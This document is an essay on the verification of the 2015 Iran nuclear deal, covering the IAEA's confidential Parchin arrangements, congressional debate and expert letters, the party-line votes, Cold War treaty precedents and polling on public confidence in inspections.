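The phrase "side deals" came from two Republicans, Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Mike Pompeo, who met IAEA officials in Vienna three days after the signing. According to the Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton, Pompeo Urge Disclosure of Complete Iran Nuclear Deal*, the officials told them that Congress, other governments and the public would not see the two arrangements. The charge of secrecy was right about the arrangements' content but not their existence, as a spokesperson for Pompeo accepted, according to Wichita Liberty's *Pompeo* (2015).

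The administration's accounts of what it knew were hard to reconcile. Press TV (2015), an Iranian state channel, quoted an American official as saying that other states did not receive the documents but that "our experts are familiar and comfortable with the contents". It also reported that Susan Rice, the national security adviser, had promised to share the documents with Congress. Cotton and Pompeo understood her to be offering only a briefing on the details, according to the Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton, Pompeo Call on Secretary Kerry to Brief Congress on Side Deals* (2015). McIntosh's *Access to IAEA Agreements With Iran Gets Controversial* (2015) reports that Kerry testified on 28 July that the administration had not seen the contents.

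Sherman gave the most precise account on 5 August, when she told the Senate Banking Committee that she and her experts had seen "the provisional documents" but not the final ones. The Hill's *Obama negotiator says she didn’t see final Iran ‘side deals’* reports that they saw them in the middle of the negotiations, when the IAEA wanted to go over technical details with American specialists. Her testimony fits Kerry's only if he meant the final texts. She offered senators a classified briefing, but they could at best hear about the arrangements from officials who had read drafts.

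Amano met members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee the same day and told them he could not release the documents. Senator Ben Cardin, the committee's senior Democrat, called the meeting helpful but "not a substitute for seeing the document", according to RFE/RL. At the Banking Committee hearing, Senator David Vitter, a Republican, asked Sherman five times whether it was appropriate that he could not read the arrangements. TheBlaze's *Watch the Tense Moment Senator Has to Ask Obama's Key Iran Deal* (2015) quotes him telling her, "I have to vote on this agreement."

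### The leaked draft

On 19 August the Associated Press (AP) reported that Iran would "use its own inspectors to investigate" Parchin. The story, carried in The Christian Science Monitor's *UN to let Iran inspect alleged nuke work site, news service reports*, relied on a draft that the AP's reporter had seen. House Speaker John Boehner said it still wasn't clear whether anyone at the White House had seen the final documents. Ed Royce, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, insisted that international inspectors should do international inspections.

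The AP then published the whole draft as *Text of draft agreement between IAEA, Iran on inspections at Parchin* (2015). It has only six items and does not contain the word "inspectors". Iran would supply photographs, videos and samples, the IAEA would "ensure the technical authenticity" of this work, and Amano would then visit as a guest. The AP's first story quoted a line allowing Iran to use its own "authenticated equipment". As the Washington Examiner reproduces it, the quotation stops just before the words "and the Agency's containers and seals", which would have shown readers that the IAEA kept some control over the samples.

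The story became less accurate as others repeated it. On Fox News, Bret Baier said Iran could apparently "do its own inspections of its own nuclear facilities", according to *Conservative Media Run With Flawed AP Report To Claim Iran Will Conduct* (2015) by Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media. This was wrong because the draft covered one building at a military base and two points outside it, and did not affect the IAEA's inspections at Natanz or any other nuclear facility.

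The AP added to the confusion by cutting the details about sampling from its report, restoring them the next morning and cutting them again that afternoon. It said it had needed the space. On 28 August it issued a correction, which the blogger Yastreblyansky (2015) reproduced in *This is not rocket science, at the front end*. The correction changed only the description of Parchin as a "nuclear site", because it was a military site where some people believed nuclear work had taken place. The AP repeated the mistake in September and corrected it again. Neither correction withdrew the main claim, although the corrected August story referred to Iran's "own experts" rather than its "own inspectors".

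Supporters of the deal went too far in treating the AP report as simply false. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Real Facts on the Iran Nuclear Deal* stated that experts and the IAEA had "corrected the record" within hours, and mentioned doubts about the draft's authenticity. Those doubts had some basis, since the transcript calls the country the "Islamic State of Iran" instead of the Islamic Republic. But the AP said two officials had confirmed that the draft matched the final version. Outsiders could not check this because the final version was confidential.

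Amano's reply, *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano*, was worded more carefully than many of the arguments that cited it. He said he was "disturbed" by claims that the agency had handed inspections over to Iran. He called the arrangements technically sound and consistent with long-established practice, but did not deny that Iranians would take the samples. The AP and Amano could both be right if Iranians took the samples and the agency remained responsible for the result.

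### Who took the samples

This turned out to be roughly what happened. On 21 September, the day after visiting Parchin, Amano told reporters that Iran had "played a part in the sample-taking process by swiping samples". His account, in *IAEA Director General Amano's Remarks to the Press on Visit to Iran* (2015), and the final assessment in December can be compared with the leaked draft:

| Leaked draft | What the IAEA later reported |
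|---|---|
| Iran provides photos and videos of agreed places, "taking into account military concerns" | The arrangement included "visual observation" |
| Iran provides seven samples from one building, and samples from two points outside the complex | Iranians swiped the samples; the agency gave no number |
| Iran uses its own "authenticated equipment" and the agency's containers and seals | The agency maintained the chain of custody |
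| The agency ensures the "technical authenticity" of the work | The work took place under the agency's "responsibility and monitoring" |
| Amano visits afterwards, "as a courtesy by Iran" | Amano and his deputy for safeguards entered the building on 20 September |

The match suggests that the draft was genuine, or close to it. It is harder to say whether its terms were normal. Heinonen, who had run the IAEA's Iran investigation from 2005 to 2010, could not think of a similar concession to any other country. Amano said the agency had let states' representatives help with such work "in certain circumstances". The Arms Control Association cited former IAEA officials who said it was established procedure for the inspected side to take swipe samples with the agency's swabs and bags. Cheryl Rofer, a former programme director at Los Alamos National Laboratory, thought it did not matter "whose hands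 do the sampling" as long as the agency planned and oversaw the work and controlled the samples afterwards.

These experts may have been talking about different procedures. In the one the Arms Control Association described, the inspected side takes the swipes "in the presence of the IAEA inspectors". Amano did not say that any inspectors were present at Parchin. He said that his own visit was the agency's first to the location and that the sampling came before it. Taken literally, this means that nobody from the IAEA was in the building when the Iranians swiped it, and that the agency monitored them from a distance, though he didn't explain how.

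Whether someone watches the sampling matters because seals protect a sample only once it is in the bag. They cannot show whether the cloth touched the dusty corner behind a pipe or a freshly painted wall. Someone watching closely, in person or perhaps by camera, could tell. The final assessment says the agency "ensured" that the samples came from the right location, which is somewhat reassuring but does not let an outside specialist judge how well it did so.

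### What the investigation found

Iran's official news agency described Amano's visit as ceremonial, according to Associated Press' *Correction* (2015). He and his deputy found no cylinder, but they noticed recent renovation, an unusual floor and a ventilation system that looked incomplete. Iran said it had always used the building to store chemicals for making explosives. The samples contained none of the explosive compounds or ingredients that the IAEA would have expected from storing such chemicals there long-term. They contained two particles of what seemed to be processed natural uranium, too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material there. In October Iran disputed the IAEA's satellite images with its own aerial photograph, so the IAEA obtained new images, which again indicated a large cylinder at the site in the summer of 2000.

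The agency concluded that its evidence did not support Iran's account of the building, and that Iran's work there since 2012 had "seriously undermined" verification. So the samples that Iranians had collected counted against Iran's account. This is only weak evidence that Iran had not rigged the sampling in its own favour, because the renovation could have removed traces of chemicals as well as of weapons tests.

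The assessment also found that Iran had made a coordinated effort relevant to developing a bomb before the end of 2003, and had modelled a nuclear explosive on computers as late as 2009. The work had not gone beyond feasibility studies, scientific studies and the acquisition of some relevant skills. The agency had no credible sign of such work after 2009, or of any diversion of nuclear material. Iran's explanations were often poor. It said it had developed a fast-acting type of detonator to prevent accidents with explosives, and listed five accidents as evidence. When the agency found that these did not fit the dates or the detonator programme, Iran listed six more, at least one of which seemed to have nothing to do with a detonator. Iran declined to discuss some other work, saying it was for conventional weapons.

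On 15 December the IAEA's 35-member board closed the investigation without opposition. Its resolution, published as *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action implementation and verification and monitoring* (2015), noted that the parties had carried out the Road-map on schedule and said this "closes the Board's consideration of this item". It did not say that Iran had answered truthfully. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Amano told the board his investigation could not "reconstruct all the details" of what Iran had done.

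Hibbs and Persbo had warned in August that the IAEA would damage its own credibility if it appeared to go easy on Iran, but that Iran might abandon the deal if the agency reported frankly. The IAEA was fairly frank, and Iran stayed in. But the six powers had drafted the resolution themselves, and they wanted the deal to begin. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Closes Iran’s Nuclear Past, Not its Future* (2015) supported closing the file but conceded that Iran had not cooperated fully, and said that this should not become a precedent. Albright had feared that it would, because other states might conclude that stonewalling works.

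### Should the IAEA have published the terms?

The IAEA mainly argued that it treats every country this way. In a statement that McIntosh prints in full, its spokesman, Fredrik Dahl, said the agency had hundreds of confidential arrangements with states. Some deal with particular facilities, and others set the terms for managed access, in which inspectors accept limits that protect military or commercial secrets. The agency's board had approved these confidentiality rules, so Amano could not waive them at the request of American senators. He also said that if he broke his word to one country, "No country will share information with us." This is a serious concern because inspectors depend heavily on what states tell them and let them see.

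Confidentiality may also have helped the IAEA get samples from Parchin at all. The draft describes Amano's visit as a courtesy to a "dignitary guest", and Iran could call it a ceremony while the IAEA called it verification. Publishing the terms would have made it harder for each side to describe the visit in the way that suited it. The AP's analysis, published by Al Arabiya as *What the secret agreement between Iran and the U.N. says* (2015), suggested that the alternative might well have been no inspection of Parchin.

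The arguments for secrecy are stronger for hiding the layout of a military base than for hiding who would take the samples. On 21 September, four days after Congress's review period ended, Amano revealed that Iranians had taken them. The disclosure did no obvious harm to the safeguards system.

Opponents argued that the Review Act entitled Congress to all the related agreements, including side agreements. If so, the 60-day review had never begun and the president could not lift sanctions, as the House Republicans' *Legislative Bulletin* (2015) explained. The House accepted this reasoning when it resolved that the president had not complied with the Act. The administration said it did not have the final texts and so could not hand them over. The Act's drafters had apparently not considered what should happen if an important document belonged to an international agency with its own secrecy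 rules.

Critics also worried that no American would witness the inspections, since Iran did not have to admit American inspectors. Chin and Lincy (2015), in *How Will Inspections Work in Iran under the Nuclear Deal?*, noted that Iran might be able to veto certain others. Inspections can be just as sound without Americans, but excluding them left Congress with no witness of its own, and it did not have the document either.

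The arrangements covered only the investigation of Iran's past activities. A US intelligence official told the AP that Parchin was not a critical part of the deal, because most of the weapons work there dated from 2003 and Iran had since cleaned the site thoroughly. The leak did not appear to change any votes in Congress. The stronger objection was that if the IAEA had made an unusual concession at Parchin, it might make another at a site that mattered more, and outsiders could not tell whether this concession was unusual.

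### Secrecy and difficulty

Withholding the terms harmed the public's ability to judge the deal in a way that its technical difficulty did not, because independent experts did not know the terms either. A citizen baffled by the 24-day process could study it or, more realistically, listen to specialists who had. When Fradkin and Libby miscounted the days, anyone with the text could correct the count. Heinonen, Rofer and the Arms Control Association knew a great deal about sampling, but for Parchin they could only say what the IAEA usually did. They could not tell the public whether inspectors would be in the room.

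Senators had not seen the separate arrangements, so a voter could not ask whether a senator she trusted had read them and was satisfied. She could ask that about the classified annex to the verification assessment, which Congress handled as it handles intelligence, by letting members read it on the public's behalf.

Secrecy also invites suspicion that technical complexity does not. Uranium enrichment is complicated by nature, but someone chose to withhold the Parchin terms, so Pompeo could ask what the administration was hiding. The IAEA made its own position worse because it could not quote the text to correct a misleading story. Amano could only ask people to believe him while many Americans were deciding whether to trust the agency.

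Publishing the arrangements would have let experts debate them in public, though it would not have settled everything. The leaked draft is easy to read, but it does not explain what "ensure the technical authenticity" means, and only someone who knows how sampling works could judge whether the answer was good enough. In August, the IAEA could have made some of this debate possible by explaining who would swipe the surfaces, who would watch and who would seal the bags, while keeping the rest confidential. It would probably have needed Iran's consent, and an Iranian lawmaker was already warning the agency not to disclose anything.

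## Whose judgement did members of Congress rely on?

On 29 July 2015 John McCain, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, said that the merits of the deal depended on whether it could be verified. "And yet we cannot even read key documents," he complained, in the committee's *Impacts of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)* (2016). Even with the documents, most members would have needed someone to tell them what the inspections could detect.

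Members of Congress had plenty of briefings. On 22 July, Ed Royce and Eliot Engel, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, led a closed session with Secretary of State John Kerry, as Royce mentions in the committee's *Implications of a Nuclear Agreement with Iran (Part III)* (2015). Most members of the House Armed Services Committee also attended a classified session with the negotiators. A week later, though, that committee's senior Democrat, Adam Smith, admitted that "we are all relatively new to this issue", according to the committee's *Potential Implications in the Region of the Iran Deal* (2016).

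The public hearings were a poor place for members to learn about the deal. At the House Foreign Affairs hearing of 28 July, each member had five minutes for both questions and answers. Ileana Ros-Lehtinen, a Florida Republican, asked whether inspectors could enter military sites, but also used her turn to ask about an Iranian general, Cuban diplomats and Palestinian statehood. Engel asked what would happen after 15 years. Kerry was starting to hand over to Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz when Royce interrupted to say that time had expired and they could answer in writing. Treasury Secretary Jack Lew suggested that another minute or two might help "those who want to understand the agreement".

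Even a clear answer was hard to evaluate. Kerry told the committee that verification had "No sunset ever". Royce replied that the 24-day process would lapse after 15 years. Royce was right, but a member who had not studied the annexes would have heard only two confident, conflicting claims.

### A physicist as the administration's witness

Moniz had taught physics at MIT for decades, and members of both parties treated him differently from the other witnesses. Bob Corker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, phoned him within hours of the Lausanne announcement in April. Corker said of Moniz that "what he says to me matters more" than what the administration's political people say, according to a news story excerpted in FDD's *Can This Man Sell the Iran Deal to Congress?* (2015). Moniz also briefed lawmakers one by one. Associated Press' *Obama's unlikely Iran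 deal MVP* quotes Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, as saying that Moniz could translate the nuclear details "in a way that even senators can understand".

Through Moniz, members also had indirect access to many other experts, and few critics could draw on comparable help. He told the House committee that nine Energy Department laboratories and sites had supported the negotiators, and that the deal was "based on science and analysis".

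But Moniz was defending his own work. The Associated Press credits him with the compromise that let Iran keep its Fordow plant open as a research centre. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, said that Congress had to validate the agreement "independently", then asked Moniz what gave him confidence in its technical safeguards. Reed also asked for the "technical insights" of Defense Secretary Ashton Carter, who had a doctorate in physics. Both men had relevant expertise, but they served in the president's cabinet, so relying on their advice was hardly independent validation.

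David Albright, the former weapons inspector, complained that Moniz spoke at "a fairly high level of generality". Mark Dubowitz ran the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank critical of the deal. He argued that a physicist could say how long Iran would need to enrich uranium for a bomb, but not whether other governments would use that time well or would still have economic leverage if Iran cheated a little at a time. Corker valued Moniz's word above that of the politicians but still opposed the deal, which suggests how much those other questions mattered.

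### Rival letters

Members of Congress soon had dozens of outside opinions on the deal to consult. The Washington Post described a "blizzard of missives" from rabbis, scientists, arms-control specialists and retired officers, in a story archived by News Sniffer as *Retired generals and admirals urge Congress to reject Iran nuclear deal*.

Twenty-nine American scientists and engineers wrote to Obama on 8 August in support of the deal. Arms Control Association's *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Deal Alert, August 11* (2015) names the organisers as Rush Holt, a physicist and former congressman, and Richard Garwin, who helped design the first hydrogen bomb. Another signer, Siegfried Hecker, had directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory for 11 years, according to The New York Times' *29 top U.S. scientists support, in letter to Obama* (2015). The full text, in The Iran Primer's *US Scientists Endorse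 Deal in Obama Letter*, calls the 24-day limit on delays "unprecedented" and says it would allow effective inspection for secret enrichment, plutonium work and "implosion tests using uranium". The words "using uranium" matter because critics worried most about tests without it.

Newspapers emphasized that six of the signers, named in Physics World, were Nobel laureates. Their prizes were for work on subjects such as superconductivity and particle physics, which qualified them to follow the science of enrichment and sampling but not to judge how well inspectors can work when a government obstructs them. Garwin, Hecker and the arms-control physicists who signed were less famous but had more relevant experience.

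Nine days later, more than 70 nonproliferation specialists called the deal "effectively verifiable" in a statement released by the Arms Control Association, *70-Plus Nuclear Nonproliferation Experts Announce Support for Iran Nuclear Deal* (2015). They had the most relevant expertise of any group that signed a letter. They included Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA; Laura Rockwood, who had worked in its legal office for 28 years; and Thomas Shea, a former safeguards official. They thought it "very likely" that the inspections would promptly detect any Iranian effort to build a weapon, even a secret one.

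The statement sounded more confident than some of its signers had on their own. Robert Einhorn, one of the signers, had elsewhere conceded some of the critics' points about the 24 days. The statement reduced such reservations to a remark that all the signers "could find ways to improve the text". Six people signed both the statement and the scientists' letter, so the two weren't wholly independent. Albright and Olli Heinonen, the former IAEA safeguards chief, had made the most detailed technical criticisms, and they signed neither.

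Retired officers were divided over the deal. Thirty-six generals and admirals backed it on 11 August. They included James Cartwright, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Joseph Hoar, who had led US forces in the Middle East, according to The Washington Times (2015). Cartwright, Hoar and colleagues (2015) wrote in *The Iran Deal Benefits U.S. National Security* that if Iran cheated, American technology, intelligence and the inspections "will reveal it", but they did not say how.

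About 190 other retired generals and admirals replied two weeks later that the deal was "unverifiable". Five volunteers had gathered their names in less than a week (The Jewish Press, 2015), and The Washington Times soon counted 214. Specialists shared some of the concerns in their letter, reproduced in ZOA's *Text of Letter from 200 Retired Generals/Admirals* (2015), such as that inspectors would have to give Iran their reasons in writing, which might expose American intelligence. But they also wrote that inspections "do not allow access to Iranian military facilities", which was wrong. The JCPOA made no exception for military sites, although Iranian ministers were telling their own public that it did. The second letter had more signatures than the first, but that did not make it more accurate. A military career prepares officers well to judge what a nuclear-armed Iran would do to the balance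 of power, or whether air strikes would work, but it gives them no special insight into swipe samples.

The Israeli government had closely followed Iran's programme for years and had more at stake than almost anyone. When Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu spoke to Congress in March 2015, he argued that inspectors can document violations but cannot stop them. He was questioning what governments would do with an inspector's report, rather than whether inspectors would detect violations. Kerry answered by quoting Efraim Halevy, a former head of the Mossad intelligence agency, and Ami Ayalon, who had run Shin Bet, the internal security service. Both had commented favourably on the deal, and their words made an impression on lawmakers, according to a press report quoted in Daily Kos' *Clear explanations of the details of the Iran nuclear agreement*. A member who wanted to follow Israeli expert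 opinion had to choose between the serving government and respected former officials.

Daryl Kimball, whose Arms Control Association organised the specialists' statement, cited it as confirmation that most experts in the field supported the deal. A list of supporters could not show that, though it may well have been true. None of the letters recorded how many people their organisers had asked or how many had refused. Congress would have learned much more from a survey of specialists with questions about particular kinds of cheating.

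### The votes by party

The September votes divided almost entirely along party lines. ProPublica's *House Vote 493* gives the party totals for the House. The Senate totals follow from *Senate Democrats Block Vote to Reject Iran Nuclear Deal, Handing Obama Victory* (Siegel, 2015) and Lincoln Daily News (2015).

| Vote | Republicans | Democrats and allied independents |
|---|---|---|
| Senate, 10 September: move towards disapproving the deal | 54 for, 0 against | 4 for, 42 against |
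| House, 11 September: approve the deal | 0 for, 244 against | 162 for, 25 against |
| Senate, 17 September: final attempt to move towards disapproval | 52 for, 0 against | 4 for, 42 against |

The four Senate Democrats who opposed the deal were Chuck Schumer, Bob Menendez, Ben Cardin and Joe Manchin. No Republican in either chamber voted for it, though The Hill's *House rejects Obama's Iran deal* reports that Thomas Massie of Kentucky voted "present". Party membership alone would have correctly predicted the votes of 96 of 100 senators on 10 September and 406 of the 431 representatives who voted yes or no the next day.

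### The reasons members gave

Schumer, the most prominent Democrat to break with Obama, published a long statement in early August. He said that both sides had strong cases and that he had decided after "deep study" (Quinn, 2015, *Leading Jewish Democrat Breaks With Obama to Oppose Iran Deal*). Inspections were his first objection. In *Why I Will Vote to Disapprove the Iran Agreement*, he called the 24-day delay "troubling" and found it more troubling that the United States could not demand an inspection on its own.

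The Arms Control Association's *Why Schumer Is 'Technically' Wrong About the Iran Deal* objected that Schumer had blurred the difference between declared and undeclared sites. The criticism is fair, but part of his argument was stronger. In a passage quoted in The Day's *Schumer gave deceptive comments on Iran deal*, he accepted that inspectors might detect radioactivity after 24 days but worried that they could not tell precisely what Iran had been doing there. Moniz's assurance about lingering particles did not fully answer that concern.

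Schumer's decision, however, depended on a forecast about Iranian politics rather than on inspections, and a nuclear physicist has no special authority on Iranian politics. He wrote that anyone who thought Iran would moderate should approve the deal, but that if Iran had not changed after ten years, the United States would be worse off with the agreement than without it. A three-day access limit would not have altered that conclusion.

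Engel also started with inspections. At the July hearing he correctly described the 24-day process and the further delays, and asked how anyone could be sure that Iran would not use the time to clean up. His account was more accurate than those of several senators. But when his turn for questions came, he said he was most disturbed that Iran could enrich uranium without limit after 15 years. He voted against the deal.

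Brad Sherman, a California Democrat who also voted no, used his turn at the same hearing to ask about sanctions and didn't mention inspectors. He asked whether Congress could punish Iran for supporting terrorism and the Syrian government without breaking the agreement, and whether Kerry would follow the law if Congress overrode a veto.

McCain said that everything depended on verification, but a few sentences later he called the deal's wider military implications "more troubling", because Iran would gain money and, eventually, access to advanced weapons. Those objections would have applied even to a perfectly verified deal.

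On the other side, a Democrat who sat on both the Foreign Relations and Armed Services committees described to the Senate spending "hours and hours" on the text and on the intelligence agencies' classified assessment of whether they could verify Iran's compliance. The senator also mentioned more than a dozen hearings and briefings with experts for and against the deal (Congressional Record, 2015). This speech is the clearest case of a member citing the verification evidence as a reason for the vote. Voters could not check the reasoning because much of the evidence was classified.

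### SALT II and the INF Treaty

Senators had faced a similar problem with Soviet missiles. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that the superpowers checked some agreements only with satellites and presumably spies, and added declarations and on-site inspections in later ones. SALT II, which Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in June 1979 to limit long-range missiles and bombers, relied on monitoring from a distance. In the Iranian revolution, the United States had just lost listening posts that it used to track Soviet missile tests. John Glenn, a Democratic senator and former astronaut, made this loss his main concern and voted against the treaty in committee. The Foreign Relations Committee approved it 9 to 6, but Carter asked the Senate to set it aside after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the full Senate never voted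 on it.

Carter's officials, who did not claim they could catch every violation, set a standard of "adequate" verification. Defense Secretary Harold Brown defined this as the ability to spot cheating large enough to threaten American security, in time to respond. Ronald Reagan's administration thought "adequate" sounded lax and demanded "effective" verification instead. But its adviser Paul Nitze told senators in 1988 that this meant the ability to detect any militarily significant violation in time to deny the Soviet Union the benefit of it. The two definitions are almost the same, and the main change was in the means of meeting them.

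The 1987 INF Treaty abolished a class of American and Soviet missiles and let each country's inspectors count them at the other's bases, watch their destruction and keep a permanent post outside a missile factory. The Senate approved it in May 1988 by 93 to 5. Even this treaty didn't give inspectors the right to go anywhere at any time. The United States had asked for such inspections but withdrew the demand when the Soviet Union seemed willing to agree, because its own agencies and defence contractors did not want Soviet inspectors in their buildings.

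The INF Treaty was easier to judge than the JCPOA. Missiles are large and countable, and because the treaty banned all of them, a single one would be evidence of cheating. American inspectors would also be there to check. Party politics was less of an obstacle too, because a Republican president with a record of hostility to the Soviet Union had negotiated the treaty. The Constitution also requires two thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, so Reagan had to satisfy both parties. In the spring of 1988 Senate leaders held up the debate until Soviet negotiators had settled several disputes about inspections in writing, so senators' technical questions could still improve the treaty. In 2015 Obama needed only enough Democrats to block a resolution against the deal, and the Security Council had already endorsed the text. Members could approve or reject the 24-day process, but they had little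 chance of shortening it.

The older standard would have clarified the 2015 debate. On Brown's or Nitze's definition, a critic must show both that Iran could hide a detonator test and that the hidden work would bring it so close to a bomb that no response would succeed. A supporter must show that governments would respond. Michael Singh of the Washington Institute doubted this in testimony to the House Armed Services Committee, noting that Russia had violated the INF Treaty without punishment. He thought allies would overlook small Iranian breaches for fear of ending the deal. Baker finds that the inspection systems of the INF Treaty and its successors had no known major failures and detected every known attempt at a serious violation. Together, the two accounts suggest that the weak point was governments' political will to respond to violations.

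At the House Foreign Affairs hearing of 22 April, Royce had quoted a Defense Department study that made the same point. The study described verification as "principally the political judgment", to which monitoring contributes. Experts can estimate the chance of detecting a secret plant, but legislators have to decide whether that chance is high enough.

### Evidence, party or pretext?

Congress as a whole did not weigh the evidence. Specialists' views on the inspections did not divide neatly by party, but every Republican who voted yes or no opposed the deal. Some had decided before there was a text. At the April hearing, Royce himself noted that negotiators had yet to settle the essentials of the inspections. At the same hearing, Ros-Lehtinen asked whether anyone could verify an agreement and answered, "no, we cannot", and Ted Poe of Texas saw "no convincing evidence" that it was possible.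 Section Q had not yet been written, so they could not have been assessing it.

But party-line voting doesn't prove that members followed orders. Republicans on the whole trusted Iran less, valued sanctions more and were readier to consider force, so they could agree with Democrats about the chance of catching a secret plant and still vote the other way. Early certainty can also be reasonable, because the details of the inspections matter very little to someone who believes that Iran will cheat and that no government will respond.

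The Democrats who opposed the deal are more informative because their party gave them no reason to. Seven of the 19 Democrats on House Foreign Affairs voted no, or 37%, against 13% of House Democrats overall, based on a comparison of the names listed by Common Dreams (2015) with the committee rolls. They included Engel, the committee's senior Democrat. Cardin, the senior Democrat on Senate Foreign Relations, also opposed the deal. The higher share on House Foreign Affairs is probably because members with strong views about Israel and Iran seek seats there, rather than because members who learned more about the deal liked it less. House Armed Services also held hearings and classified briefings, yet only 3 of its 26 Democrats with a vote opposed the deal, about the same share as in the party as a whole.

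Dissent also carried less political risk as the vote approached. Manchin announced his opposition two days beforehand, according to the Jewish Journal. By then, supporters already had more than the 34 senators needed to sustain a veto. Schumer took a greater risk by declaring his opposition a month earlier, when the outcome was less certain.

Some members probably used inspections to justify decisions they had made on other grounds. Schumer, Engel and McCain each raised inspections early in their reasons and made them sound decisive, but each also had another objection that a much better access rule would not have resolved. "24 days" also made a good slogan because it was far easier to explain than a forecast of Iranian politics in 2030. Still, a reason may be sincere even if it wouldn't have been enough by itself. Engel's question about cleaning up sites was precise, and specialists were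 asking it too. Supporters deserve the same scrutiny, since no Democrat who praised the verification said how bad it would have had to be for them to oppose the deal.

Party explains most of the result, and views about Iran and Israel explain much of the dissent within the parties. The evidence about inspections may have moved a few undecided members, but it is hard to name one whose vote clearly depended on it.

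### Deferring to experts who disagree

A member of Congress who knows little about centrifuges and has two months to decide will usually do better by relying on experts. Experts who disagree can still be useful. Both supporters and critics of the 24-day limit expected inspectors to catch a large uranium plant. When experts with opposite leanings agree on something, a layperson has good reason to accept it, because at least some of them would have preferred a different conclusion. Experts also challenge one another's claims. Heinonen's objections, for example, made it harder for the administration to present the Kalaye case as proof that Iran could hide nothing.

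Deferring to experts was less helpful where they disagreed. Members could not easily tell who was right about a small plant built for quick removal. If they had gone by the number of signatures, they would have sided with the scientists on one day and the opposing officers on another. Credentials were a better guide and favoured the nonproliferation specialists, but some of those specialists had worked on the negotiations, and the organiser of their statement was campaigning for the deal. With so many experts available, a member could also make up her mind first and then find one to cite, which would make her judgement look better founded without improving it.

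Experts also had no special authority on whether a given chance of detection justified a vote for the deal. Suppose they had all agreed that Iran had a one in five chance of hiding a small plant for a year. A senator might reasonably have accepted that risk if she thought the alternative was war, or refused it if she thought sanctions would produce a better deal. She could have relied on the experts for the estimate, but she owed voters her own reasons for accepting or refusing the risk.

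## What did Americans know and think about the inspections?

The Pew Research Center polled 2,002 American adults about the deal in the week beginning 14 July 2015, the day negotiators concluded it. Of these, 79% had heard at least a little about the agreement and 35% had heard a lot. According to Pew's *Iran Nuclear Agreement Meets With Public Skepticism* (2015), 45% of those who had heard of it had at least a fair amount of confidence in monitoring and 54% had little or none. Hardly any of them can have read the agreement's 159 pages, but only 1% gave no answer about monitoring, compared with 14% who had no opinion on the deal itself.

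Among people who had heard of the deal, 69% of Democrats had at least a fair amount of confidence in the monitoring, compared with 42% of independents and 22% of Republicans. Education made much less difference, with 50% of college graduates confident and 43% of people who had not gone beyond high school. Pew asked about the ability of "the U.S. and international agencies" to monitor Iran, so a Republican with no confidence may have been thinking of the Obama administration rather than the IAEA. Pew didn't ask about the 24 days or any other inspection rule.

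In the same group, 38% approved of the deal and 48% disapproved. Confidence in the monitoring was much higher among those who approved (75%) than among those who disapproved (21%). One poll cannot show whether people backed the deal because they trusted the inspections or trusted the inspections because they backed the deal. Only half of supporters had even a fair amount of confidence that Iran's leaders would keep their side of the deal, so supporters seem to have accepted Obama's argument that it rested on verification rather than trust.

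### Support fell, but confidence in monitoring hardly moved

Pew polled another 1,004 adults on 3–7 September, after the summer's arguments about the 24 days and Parchin. The results are in Pew Research Center's *Support for Iran Nuclear Agreement Falls* (2015):

| | July | September |
|---|---|---|
| Had heard at least a little about the deal | 79% | 69% |
| Approved, all adults | 33% | 21% |
| Disapproved, all adults | 45% | 49% |
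| Approved, those who had heard of it | 38% | 27% |
| Disapproved, those who had heard of it | 48% | 57% |
| Confident in monitoring, all adults | 46% | 42% |

Between July and September, the fall was 12 points among all adults, or 11 among those who had heard of the deal. Subtracting September's 21% from July's 38% gives 17 points, but the July figure leaves out people who had not heard of the deal and the September figure includes them. The 11-point fall also compares slightly different groups. Awareness held steady among Republicans but dropped among Democrats and independents, so those who had heard of the deal were a more Republican group in September than in July.

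The four-point dip in confidence could be due to chance, given the size of the two samples, but the fall in approval is too large for that. A loss of faith in the inspections therefore probably doesn't explain the deal's loss of support. Disapproval rose only slightly, while the share with no opinion rose from 22% to 30%. Democrats (64%) were still far more confident in the monitoring than Republicans (23%).

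Democrats and Republicans who followed the debate most closely disagreed the most. In September, 76% of Democrats who had heard a lot about the deal approved of it, and 90% of Republicans who had heard a lot disapproved, much as in July. Following the news may not have been what divided them, since people who follow politics closely also tend to be the firmest partisans. In July, about half of those who had heard "nothing at all" about the deal still gave an opinion, with 36% disapproving and 13% approving.

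### How much depended on the question

In the same week as Pew's July poll, The Washington Post and ABC News found 56% of Americans in favour of the deal and 37% against. Their question described the deal as lifting sanctions "in exchange for Iran agreeing not to produce nuclear weapons", and said that international inspectors would monitor Iran's facilities and that sanctions would return if Iran broke the agreement. Pew did not describe the deal in its question, and its analysts thought this could explain the different results. The gap was largest among Republicans, of whom only 13% approved of the deal in Pew's poll but 41% supported it in the Post's. National Review's *Some Friendly Wording for the Iran Deal* objected that the description included only the appealing parts and omitted others, such as the billions of dollars in assets that Iran would get back.

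The Jewish Virtual Library has collected the wording and results of many of the 2015 polls. These are some of them, with Pew's figures for all adults and the September dates for the Post from Jewish Journal's *Tracking public opinion on Iran* (2015):

| Poll | What the question described or offered | For | Against | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 14–20 July | No terms | 33% | 45% | 22% |
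| Post/ABC, 16–19 July | Sanctions relief, no weapons, inspectors, renewed sanctions | 56% | 37% | 7% |
| Los Angeles Jewish Journal, July | Sanctions relief, limits on Iran, and the choice "don't know enough to say" | 28% | 24% | 48% |
| Monmouth University, August | The deal's aim, and the choice "not sure" | 27% | 32% | 41% |
| Pew, 3–7 September | No terms | 21% | 49% | 30% |
| Post/ABC, 7–10 September, one half | Sanctions relief, no weapons, inspectors, renewed sanctions | 51% | 41% | 8% |
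| Post/ABC, 7–10 September, other half | Sanctions relief, no weapons | 45% | 44% | 11% |

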